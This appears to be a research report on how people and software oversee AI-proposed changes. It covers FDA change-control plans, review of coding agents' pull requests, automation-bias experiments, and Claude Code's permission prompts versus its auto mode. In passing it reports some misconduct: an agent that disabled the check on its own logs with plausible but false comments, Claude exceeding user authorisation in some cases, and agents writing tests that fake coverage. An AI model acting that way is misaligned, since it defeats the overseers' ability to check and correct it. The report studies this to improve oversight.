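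A change outside the plan does not always need a new submission, since minor changes to a device often don't need one. The current guidance explains when a modification still requires a submission and includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Which changes a plan can cover is sometimes debatable. The 2024 draft treats a hypothetical change involving arrhythmia alarms for hospital use as unsuitable for a plan. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* identifies no obvious new risk in that change and describes the exclusion as unclear. If specialist advisers can't tell why a change is excluded, an engineer may struggle to classify a less familiar one.

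### Accountability, workload and delay

Sign-off on each change makes it easy to identify the approver, but it is less clear what that person has accepted responsibility for, especially if they had ten minutes to read code they didn't write. Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent stays responsible for its work even if they did not approve each step. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. Like sign-off, this makes someone answerable, but it doesn't have a second person review the change.

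Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer is responsible for following the protocol, and Brown and Szewczyk note that the manufacturer also has labelling and quality-system obligations. The FDA reviews the plan but not each later release, and its reviewers have no sales targets. A software company that approved its own plans would lose this independence unless people outside the product team reviewed them.

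The two methods also create work at different times. Suppose 50 junior and mid-level engineers each make six AI-assisted changes a week, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Senior sign-off then takes 100 hours a week, or ten hours for each of ten senior engineers. If AI doubles the number of changes, each senior engineer has to either spend half of a 40-hour week on reviews or read less carefully.

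Brandwine expects them to read less carefully. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job", and he compares them with hospital staff who stop responding to false alarms. The comparison is plausible, but he argues from experience, not from measurements of code review. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, so it would benefit commercially if customers dropped these approvals. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but those companies sell AI products too.

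A plan agreed in advance, as in the FDA's method, takes more work at the start. If people need 60 hours to write and review the plan, and it saves 20 minutes on each later change, it starts to save time only after 180 changes. A team that edits one prompt once a week would need almost three and a half years to make that many changes, while a company that makes hundreds of similar edits a week could do so within days. Small teams may therefore be better off reviewing each edit.

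Individual sign-off delays every change, though the wait may be short unless the senior engineers have a backlog. The FDA's method puts most of the delay before the first release, and the manufacturer has to wait again if a later change needs its own submission. In a webinar on the 2024 draft, FDA staff urged companies to discuss their plans with the agency early. Neither Amazon's public statements nor the guidance's summary includes figures for the time gained or lost.

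### When an edit has effects nobody foresaw

The best argument for individual sign-off is that a person who reviews each change can respond to something new. If an agent proposes a tool that no policy mentions, a senior engineer can stop it, ask for a test or call in a colleague from finance. This helps only when the reviewer recognises that the change is unusual.

A plan excludes unfamiliar types of change, which is safe but slow. The excluded changes include safety fixes, which are often the most urgent. But nobody writing the plan could have assessed a fix for a fault they didn't expect. For a software agent, restoring the previous version can often reduce the harm while people examine the new fix. This may not work for a medical device if the previous version has the same fault.

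A greater danger is an edit that fits the plan and passes its tests but has an effect the tests don't measure. A plan that allowed small wording changes if they passed a standard set of evals would probably have permitted the length limits that made Claude Code worse at coding. Individual sign-off did not prevent that release either, but a weak test in a plan can let through every later edit with the same fault.

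The FDA's approach is therefore only as good as its modification protocol. Showing that the approach works would require data from devices in use, such as a comparison of safety problems after updates made under a plan with those after updates the FDA reviewed separately. The FDA accepts a plan before any of the changes exist, so its acceptance isn't evidence that the approach works.

A company could adapt the method for its agents without the FDA's paperwork. A plan for a customer-support agent might let an optimiser reword help articles and the descriptions of tools that only look things up. Each edit would have to pass held-out tests without breaking any case on a protected list, and would then go to a small share of customers before the rest. Changes to refund limits, permissions or the tests would need a named person's approval. The plan should lapse when the team switches to a new language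 model.

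## How people review machine-written pull requests

Any sign-off rule depends on the approver reading the change. The best evidence on whether approvers do so comes from public software projects, where coding agents have opened millions of pull requests and anyone can inspect the records.

Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The pull requests are mostly from 2025, when agents were much weaker, so their merge rates are probably out of date, though reviewers' habits may have changed less.

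### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 machine-written pull requests, all from repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 that had one, agents alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. A person therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

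The researchers compared agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same repositories to see whether people treat agents' work differently. They first removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that agents had written.

| Who left a recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
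| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Most pull requests in these projects therefore had no visible human review, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

Whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on the author. The study's totals imply that, in the popular repositories outside this comparison, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and a person took part in reviewing only 10%.

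People comment differently on pull requests written by agents and by people. On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments count as human review in the study, but that category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), so it may overstate how much checking people did.

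The figures can understate how much review happens, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented, even though a maintainer may have read every line before merging it. They also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### Why merge rates differ

Published merge rates for agents' pull requests vary, even when studies use the same dataset. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests it examined. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 63.1% for a narrower sample of 9,799 pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars.

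| Agent | Merged, larger sample | Merged, narrower sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 71.0% of 3,989 |
| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 71.4% of 788 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 61.0% of 213 |
| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 53.6% of 3,380 |
| Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 58.7% of 1,429 |

Most of the difference between the two overall merge rates comes from Codex, which wrote 65% of the larger sample and 41% of the narrower one. If every agent had kept its merge rate from the larger sample, the different mix of agents would have lowered the overall rate from 71.5% to about 65%. Without Codex, the rate in the larger sample is 51%. The narrower sample also leaves out pull requests that were still open, which may be why Copilot has a much higher merge rate there.

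The table is not a reliable ranking of the agents. With some agents, a user reviews the work before opening a pull request and filters out some of the bad changes. Others open a pull request as soon as they start work, so their failures are recorded too. The agents also do different jobs, and merge rates vary by type of task. Unmerged pull requests tend to change more lines and files and to fail more automated checks.

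Comparisons between agents' pull requests and human ones are more informative within the same project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of popular repositories in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. It also cites a study that compared pull requests made with Claude Code to others by the same developers in the same projects, which again merged fewer of those made with the agent. That rules out differences between developers as the explanation, though developers may give an agent different tasks than they do themselves.

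### What a merge or a rejection shows

A merge does not show that anyone checked the change. Peralta and colleagues read the records of 364 merged pull requests and found no visible feedback or correction on 79.1% of them. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer commented, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added code. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. The corrections commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions rather than the core of the change.

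The record of a merge without comments doesn't show whether a maintainer read the code closely and found nothing wrong or merged it without opening a file. The share of merged pull requests that show feedback or correction also varies by agent. Of 167 merged Codex pull requests, 165 showed none, while 29 of Copilot's 49 showed some.

The researchers call their sample "human-reviewed", but many of its pull requests probably had no human comments. They meant to exclude such pull requests but removed only 1,249 of 11,048, whereas Duma and colleagues found a person taking part in only 16% of a similar sample.

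Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Among 353 rejected pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found clear evidence of a faulty change in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as when someone else had already fixed the problem, the discussion had gone quiet, or the pull request was only a test. Nobody had left a reason for the other 33.1%. One Copilot pull request went through extensive discussion, several revisions and repeated automated checks before a maintainer closed it without recording why.

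Of the explained rejections, 53% were for faulty work. That share was 74% for Codex and 35% for Devin, so an agent's rejection rate is a poor guide to how often its code is wrong.

Studies also differ on the main reason pull requests are rejected. *VeeReview* cites one that sorted 306 unmerged bug fixes by reason. Inactivity was the largest category, at 17.3%, while failed automated checks made up only 6.9%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study of rejected pull requests with review comments, in which faulty behaviour was the main reason. Reviewers who comment usually have a fault to point out, so both findings can be right.

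The same problem affects the acceptance rates that vendors publish for automated prompt edits, such as Decagon's 93%.

### Who bears the cost of review

An agent can write a large change in minutes, but a person still needs time to understand it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

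Other studies cited in the paper support these impressions. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study of 294 repositories estimated that first-time and other one-off contributors had their work merged about 18% less often than they would have without the influx of AI submissions. Careless submissions may therefore also hurt newcomers who did their work properly.

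Reviewers have responded by asking for more before they start a review. Two-thirds of the respondents want an AI-written change to pass its automated tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, generic description. Only 19.2% said they applied the same requirements to everyone.

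Some respondents suggested matching the evidence to the type of change. For instance, an AI-written database change would come with a note on how to reverse it. That seems more useful than asking for more tests in general, because it gives reviewers the information they are likely to need for that kind of change.

Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved.

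### What evidence reviewers say they want

A second paper from the same survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), examines what convinces reviewers. The table combines results from both papers. Because the same 239 people answered, the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

| Reviewer's answer | For human-written code | For AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
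| High or very high trust at the outset | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks a change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Likely to accept a refactoring that passes its tests without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, produced the largest gap of the eight kinds of change in the survey, probably because it is easy to claim that nothing has changed and hard to test that claim. The gap was much smaller for security code, where only 8.4% of respondents would accept even a person's change without more explanation.

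Respondents were less willing to rely on tests for AI-written code, partly because an agent may have written the tests too. One complained that agents produce huge numbers of tests that invent data or miss critical cases while making coverage look perfect. Respondents therefore said they would spend a larger share of their time running the code themselves, and 20.5% said they would rewrite some of the logic to check it, compared with 11.1% for code written by a person.

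These answers describe what people believe they do. The question about accepting AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so the survey probably exaggerates the effect of authorship on those answers. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept an incorrect revision. This result fits laboratory findings on automation bias better than it fits the survey answers, which suggest that reviewers are wary.

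### What review agents contribute

Software companies increasingly offer agents that review pull requests as well as agents that write them. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from 2024 to April 2026. Agents had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The true number is higher, because the method finds only agents that leave a recognisable signature. In the popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, agents had reviewed about 35%.

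In 84% of the AI-reviewed cases, a product had reviewed its own work. paddo objected to Anthropic's process on the grounds that a model may miss the same faults when it reviews as when it writes, and this objection could therefore apply to much of the automated review on GitHub. Using a different company's reviewer would add little delay, because the first automated review typically arrived within about five minutes whichever product did it.

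Fast reviews are little use if developers ignore the comments. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) cite a large study in which developers acted on 60% of human review comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from review agents. In their own data, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only agents commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people commented on. They conclude that review agents should assist people, not replace them.

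The conclusion is reasonable, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it, because a maintainer who wants a change is more likely both to comment on it and to merge it. Nobody may have wanted many of the pull requests that received only automated comments.

Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noisy comments. They searched the comments on the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, looking for words connected with serious problems such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. In 59 of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words. But they didn't apply the same measure to the 127 that projects merged, so we can't tell whether those comments were any better. A keyword search could also miss useful comments that use other words.

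The best evidence for automated review comes from individual faults. Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code caching bug that human reviewers had missed, and in paddo's rough figures, more than half of the extra reviews by other companies' models found a serious bug. These cases show that automated review can catch what people overlook, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers would need to give people and agents the same set of changes, some with known faults, and count both the faults found and the false alarms. None of the AIDev studies here does this.

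A review agent can also be useful even if developers ignore most of its comments. If an agent leaves 20 comments that take ten minutes to read, and one of them prevents an outage, reading them was worthwhile. Some of the survey's respondents already run an AI review first to catch common mistakes, which leaves the human reviewer more time for design and risk. This seems to be the best use of review agents at present.

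### Whether maintainers accept code that passes its tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests are a good substitute for a maintainer's judgement. It asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who wrote each one. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes.

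They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR measured the models against that baseline:

adjusted rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards.

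The result probably overstates the problem for current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas human contributors normally can. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

The 68% baseline is at least as relevant to sign-off as the main result. Maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had accepted. They couldn't run the usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since the original merges, but the figure still suggests that approval depends a good deal on who gives it and when. The disagreements were often about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated these patches as 90% ready on average.

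Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so a different but correct solution may fail them. METR looked for such cases in 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

Cognition, the company that makes Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* and argued that correct code is now the minimum and the harder test is whether a maintainer would merge it. In the next version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch was graded with hidden tests that checked what the code did and a scoring guide, written by maintainers, that covered regressions, clean builds, style and the project's conventions.

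Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This suggests that even the strongest agents still fall well short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. It doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult problems and the agent gets no help. The score also isn't comparable with METR's "roughly half", which came from easier tasks and older models.

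FrontierCode also supports the case for automation, because once maintainers have written down what would make them reject a patch, software can apply much of that standard to thousands of patches without asking them again.

Google DeepMind's figures come from real work rather than a benchmark. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Steering could mean correcting the agent partway through or explaining the task better, so the figure doesn't show that final approval catches many problems. Reviewers may also have checked the other 12% and found nothing to change.

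### What carries over to prompt edits

Approval records have the same weakness for prompt edits as for pull requests. A log in which one person accepted 200 prompt edits doesn't show whether they read any of them, and a reviewer may have rejected a good edit because they were busy. With little effort, teams can make these records more useful by logging which failed test cases the reviewer opened and asking for a short reason with each rejection.

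Prompt edits, like code changes, can pass their tests and still be unacceptable, though for different reasons. Maintainers often reject working code because someone will have to maintain it. A clumsy sentence in a prompt is usually less of a problem. The more serious worry is behaviour that the evals don't cover, such as an agent that answers correctly but annoys customers.

Some of the problems in public projects should be less common inside a company. Strangers send open-source maintainers duplicate fixes and then disappear. A company's improvement pipeline works on the company's own agent, and a known team is responsible for it. Prompt edits are also usually shorter than code changes, although Nubank's optimiser expanded a 12-line judge prompt to about 80 lines.

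Code changes and prompt edits differ most in how a reviewer can check them. More than half of the survey's respondents approve AI-written code mainly by reasoning through its critical cases, which works because code follows rules that a person can trace. Nobody can trace a new sentence through a language model in the same way, so the reviewer of a prompt edit needs to see the old and new outputs. For example, the hearsay procedure in Mitra and Mahmud's study seemed sensible but broke six answers.

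Reviewers may also give a prompt edit too little scrutiny because it looks like documentation. Two-thirds of respondents said they would probably accept an AI-written documentation update without further explanation if its tests passed, compared with 7.5% for complex new features. But a paragraph added to a support agent's prompt can have as much effect as a complex new feature. Teams should therefore base the level of review on what the agent can do, such as issue refunds, rather than on how technical the diff looks.

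## Experiments on people who check automated advice

An approval log can't show how many bad changes the approver missed, because nobody knows which of the accepted changes were bad. Experimenters avoid this problem by putting known errors into a machine's advice and counting how often people catch them.

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice although better information is available, as when an engineer approves a harmful prompt edit because the optimiser recommended it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an engineer reads only the regressions a tool lists and so overlooks one it left out.

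### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

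Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. But someone who ignored the gauges and always followed the aid would have got 88 right, so the students' checking added less than one correct response per 100 events. They corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors but mishandled about five of the 88 events it had got right.

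Unlike an engineer reading a diff, the students were steering with a joystick the whole time. The result probably applies better to an engineer who approves edits between other tasks than to one who sets aside an hour to review them.

### Why training and a second person helped so little

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid or telling students during training that they must check each one. Training that explained the two errors cut commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

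The second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might have caught more. Even so, when a company requires two approvals, as Amazon reportedly did for its critical systems, the second may not double the chance of catching a fault.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't fix it. They attribute much of the problem to attention, so a reviewer with the expertise to recognize a bad edit may still miss it when focused on something else.

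Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and leads organisations to respond with training, which addresses only some of the causes. A reviewer with 200 edits to check may treat an empty list of regressions as a sign that an edit is safe, which is a sensible shortcut if the list is usually right. A reviewer who is told to rely on the list less still doesn't know which edits need a closer look.

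### Rejecting good advice after seeing a mistake

People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. After watching the algorithm perform, participants were more reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

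This paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, though writers often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. The effect fits the case of an engineer whose optimiser once wrote an absurd prompt and who now rejects its sensible proposals too.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. Letting reviewers reword a proposed edit, as Fin does, may therefore make them more willing to accept it. But it doesn't necessarily improve their judgement, so the reworded edit needs its own test. Two of Nubank's manual revisions made its card-management agent worse.

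### When a person and a machine do worse than one of them alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone. It did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect.

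The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design for all three. The table shows accuracy on two of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
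|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task overrule it when they shouldn't. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an engineer does in sign-off.

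This is a serious argument against requiring sign-off for every edit. An engineer can't easily predict how a reworded tool description will change an agent's behaviour, but a held-out test can measure the change. This case resembles the hotel review experiment, where the person's vote made the results worse. A proposal to raise a refund limit is closer to the bird experiment, because the engineer knows things about the company that no test contains.

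These experiments are only partly comparable to engineer sign-off. They appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are old, and their results varied widely. Most scored accuracy or something like it, whereas a team may accept losing several good edits to stop one that would empty a customer's account. An approver who can only block edits, not push through one that failed its tests, also has fewer ways to do damage than the participants had.

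### Developers who judge machine-written fixes

Experiments with software are more recent and closer to the work of approving edits. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. For each one, participants compared two patches that had passed the relevant tests, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their choice. Language models had written all the patches.

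The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals. When the researchers attributed the chosen patch to a language model, participants switched to the other one in 17.2% of cases, compared with 6.5% when the researchers attributed it to a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but so few cases could easily fail to show an effect as large as the students'.

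The label doesn't always have this effect. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) had participants review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, and varied the programmer's job title and a note on whether the programmer had used AI. The programmer's seniority biased the ratings, but the AI note did not. Marking an edit as machine-written is therefore not a dependable way to make reviewers careful. When a senior engineer forwards an edit, hiding that engineer's name might help more.

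Participants' preference for patches they understood is more worrying than the labels. A patch that scored one point higher on a five-point scale for how well they understood its fix had about 2.5 times the odds of being chosen. About 82% said the code comments influenced them. Clear code is an advantage, but an edit's explanation can be clear but false, like the comments written by the agent that disabled the check on its own logs.

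The professionals also mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students, and paid more attention to good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed their tests. Reviewing this way is efficient if the tests are good, but it leads to an omission error if the tests have a gap.

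Because every patch in this experiment was plausible, it measures preference, not how often people accept a bad fix. Surveys don't measure that rate either. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 respondents had at some time accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug, and only 25% said they read every line before running it. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any experienced reviewer could say the same about code from colleagues.

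Explanations and other AI help have done less for reviewers than designers hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence statements from the AI significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance raise more minor issues but do not find a greater number of serious defects. Explaining why an edit should work seems to make it more persuasive without helping the reviewer judge whether it works.

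### What Claude Code's approval rate shows

The largest recent experiment on inattentive approval comes from Anthropic. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

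Both careful and careless users could approve 97% of requests. A perfectly attentive user who gets 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous, would reject those 30 and approve 97%. If 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected 3% at random without reading any would also approve 97%, but would let through 48 or 49 of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had become more sensible.

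Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, which suggests that they read some requests. This evidence is limited, though, since a user may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which has a second model review each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

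The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both a person and the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers therefore provided little of the benefit usually cited for keeping a person in the process, which is that people notice different things from the machine.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

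The comparison needs to be treated with care, partly because Anthropic had a product decision to defend. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this experiment, even though a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In its earlier tests, auto mode stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, which is reassuring on that point. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. These were harder to judge than the planted commands because they usually depended on whether something the user had said earlier counted as permission.

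None of this fully explains a gap of 75 percentage points. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Engineers probably catch more than 13.6% of harmful prompt edits, because a proposed edit usually arrives with a diff and some evidence, and nobody is waiting for it. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts someone in the middle of a task and takes a second to dismiss. A team that has never planted a harmful edit to test its reviewers doesn't know how much higher their catch rate is.

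### What a drop in attention costs

Suppose an optimiser proposes 1,000 edits, of which 50 are harmful. The reviewer catches 60% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

harmful edits released = 50 × 0.40 = 20

good edits released = 950 × 0.90 = 855

share of released edits that are harmful = 20 / 875 = 2.3%

If the reviewer's attention falls and the catch rate drops to 20%, 40 harmful edits get through. The last row of the table shows what happens if the team releases every edit.

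| Reviewer | Harmful edits released | Good edits released | Harmful share | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 87.5% |
| Catches 20% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 100% |

The number of harmful releases doubles, but the approval rate rises by only two percentage points, so a manager watching the approval rate would probably not notice.

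The attentive reviewer rejects 95 good edits to stop 30 harmful ones, or about three for each. The inattentive one rejects 95 to stop ten. The team might be better off with no reviewer if the harmful edits only make an agent's greetings clumsier, but even the inattentive reviewer may be worth keeping if those edits make the agent pay refunds to the wrong people. In practice, someone who has stopped reading would also reject fewer good edits, which reduces the harm of the lapse and pushes the approval rate closer to 97%.

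### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Showing regressions beside the diff** has the most direct support. Skitka wanted to know whether people in a simulator who followed wrong instructions had discounted the correct reading on the screen or never looked at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and an engine gauge disagreed about which engine to shut down, and stated how reliable each one was. With both sources in front of them, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed the more reliable source, which suggests that people in the simulator hadn't looked. A choice on paper is easier than a live one, but the result favours putting contrary evidence where the approver can't avoid seeing it.

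*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval screen showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking installation script approves whatever code is inside it. A diff of a model's prompt has the same defect, because it shows the new sentence but not the answers that sentence breaks.

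How software arranges evidence may matter as well as how much it shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a good test of this. It assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens and had each make 12 decisions. Two screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around the combined effect of the agent's actions, so any difference in results between them must come from the arrangement. A team could run the same comparison on its own reviewers, using past edits whose effects it knows.

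**Judging before seeing the advice** has indirect support. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes that cancelled out. People who see the machine's answer first are likely to repeat its mistakes, which removes that benefit. For a prompt edit, the reviewer could compare old and new outputs without knowing which prompt produced which, choose the better ones, and then read the optimiser's case for the change. This takes longer, and it helps only if the reviewer notices things the graders don't, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

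**Asking for fewer decisions** is one response to the fall from 17% to 5% in that experiment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up attention. Some users also turn off approval requests themselves. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, the user had turned on automatic approval, and Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

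In the invented example, reviewing only some of the edits is safer only if the software sorts them well enough. Suppose it picks 200 of the 1,000 edits for review and releases the rest, and the reviewer, with less to read, again catches 60% of the harmful edits they see. If 40 of the 50 harmful edits are among the 200, the reviewer stops 24 and 26 get through. When a tired reviewer checks all 1,000, 40 get through, and the team loses 95 good edits instead of 16. But if the software sorts no better than chance, only ten harmful edits reach the reviewer and 44 get through. The 200 must include at least 17 of the 50 harmful edits for fewer to get through than when a tired reviewer checks everything.

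Bundling many small edits together is probably a poor way to reduce the number of decisions, because a reviewer who likes nine of the changes may let the tenth through. It makes more sense to have people approve a plan or a set of limits, as the FDA does, and let software apply it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but far too uncertain to support a conclusion.

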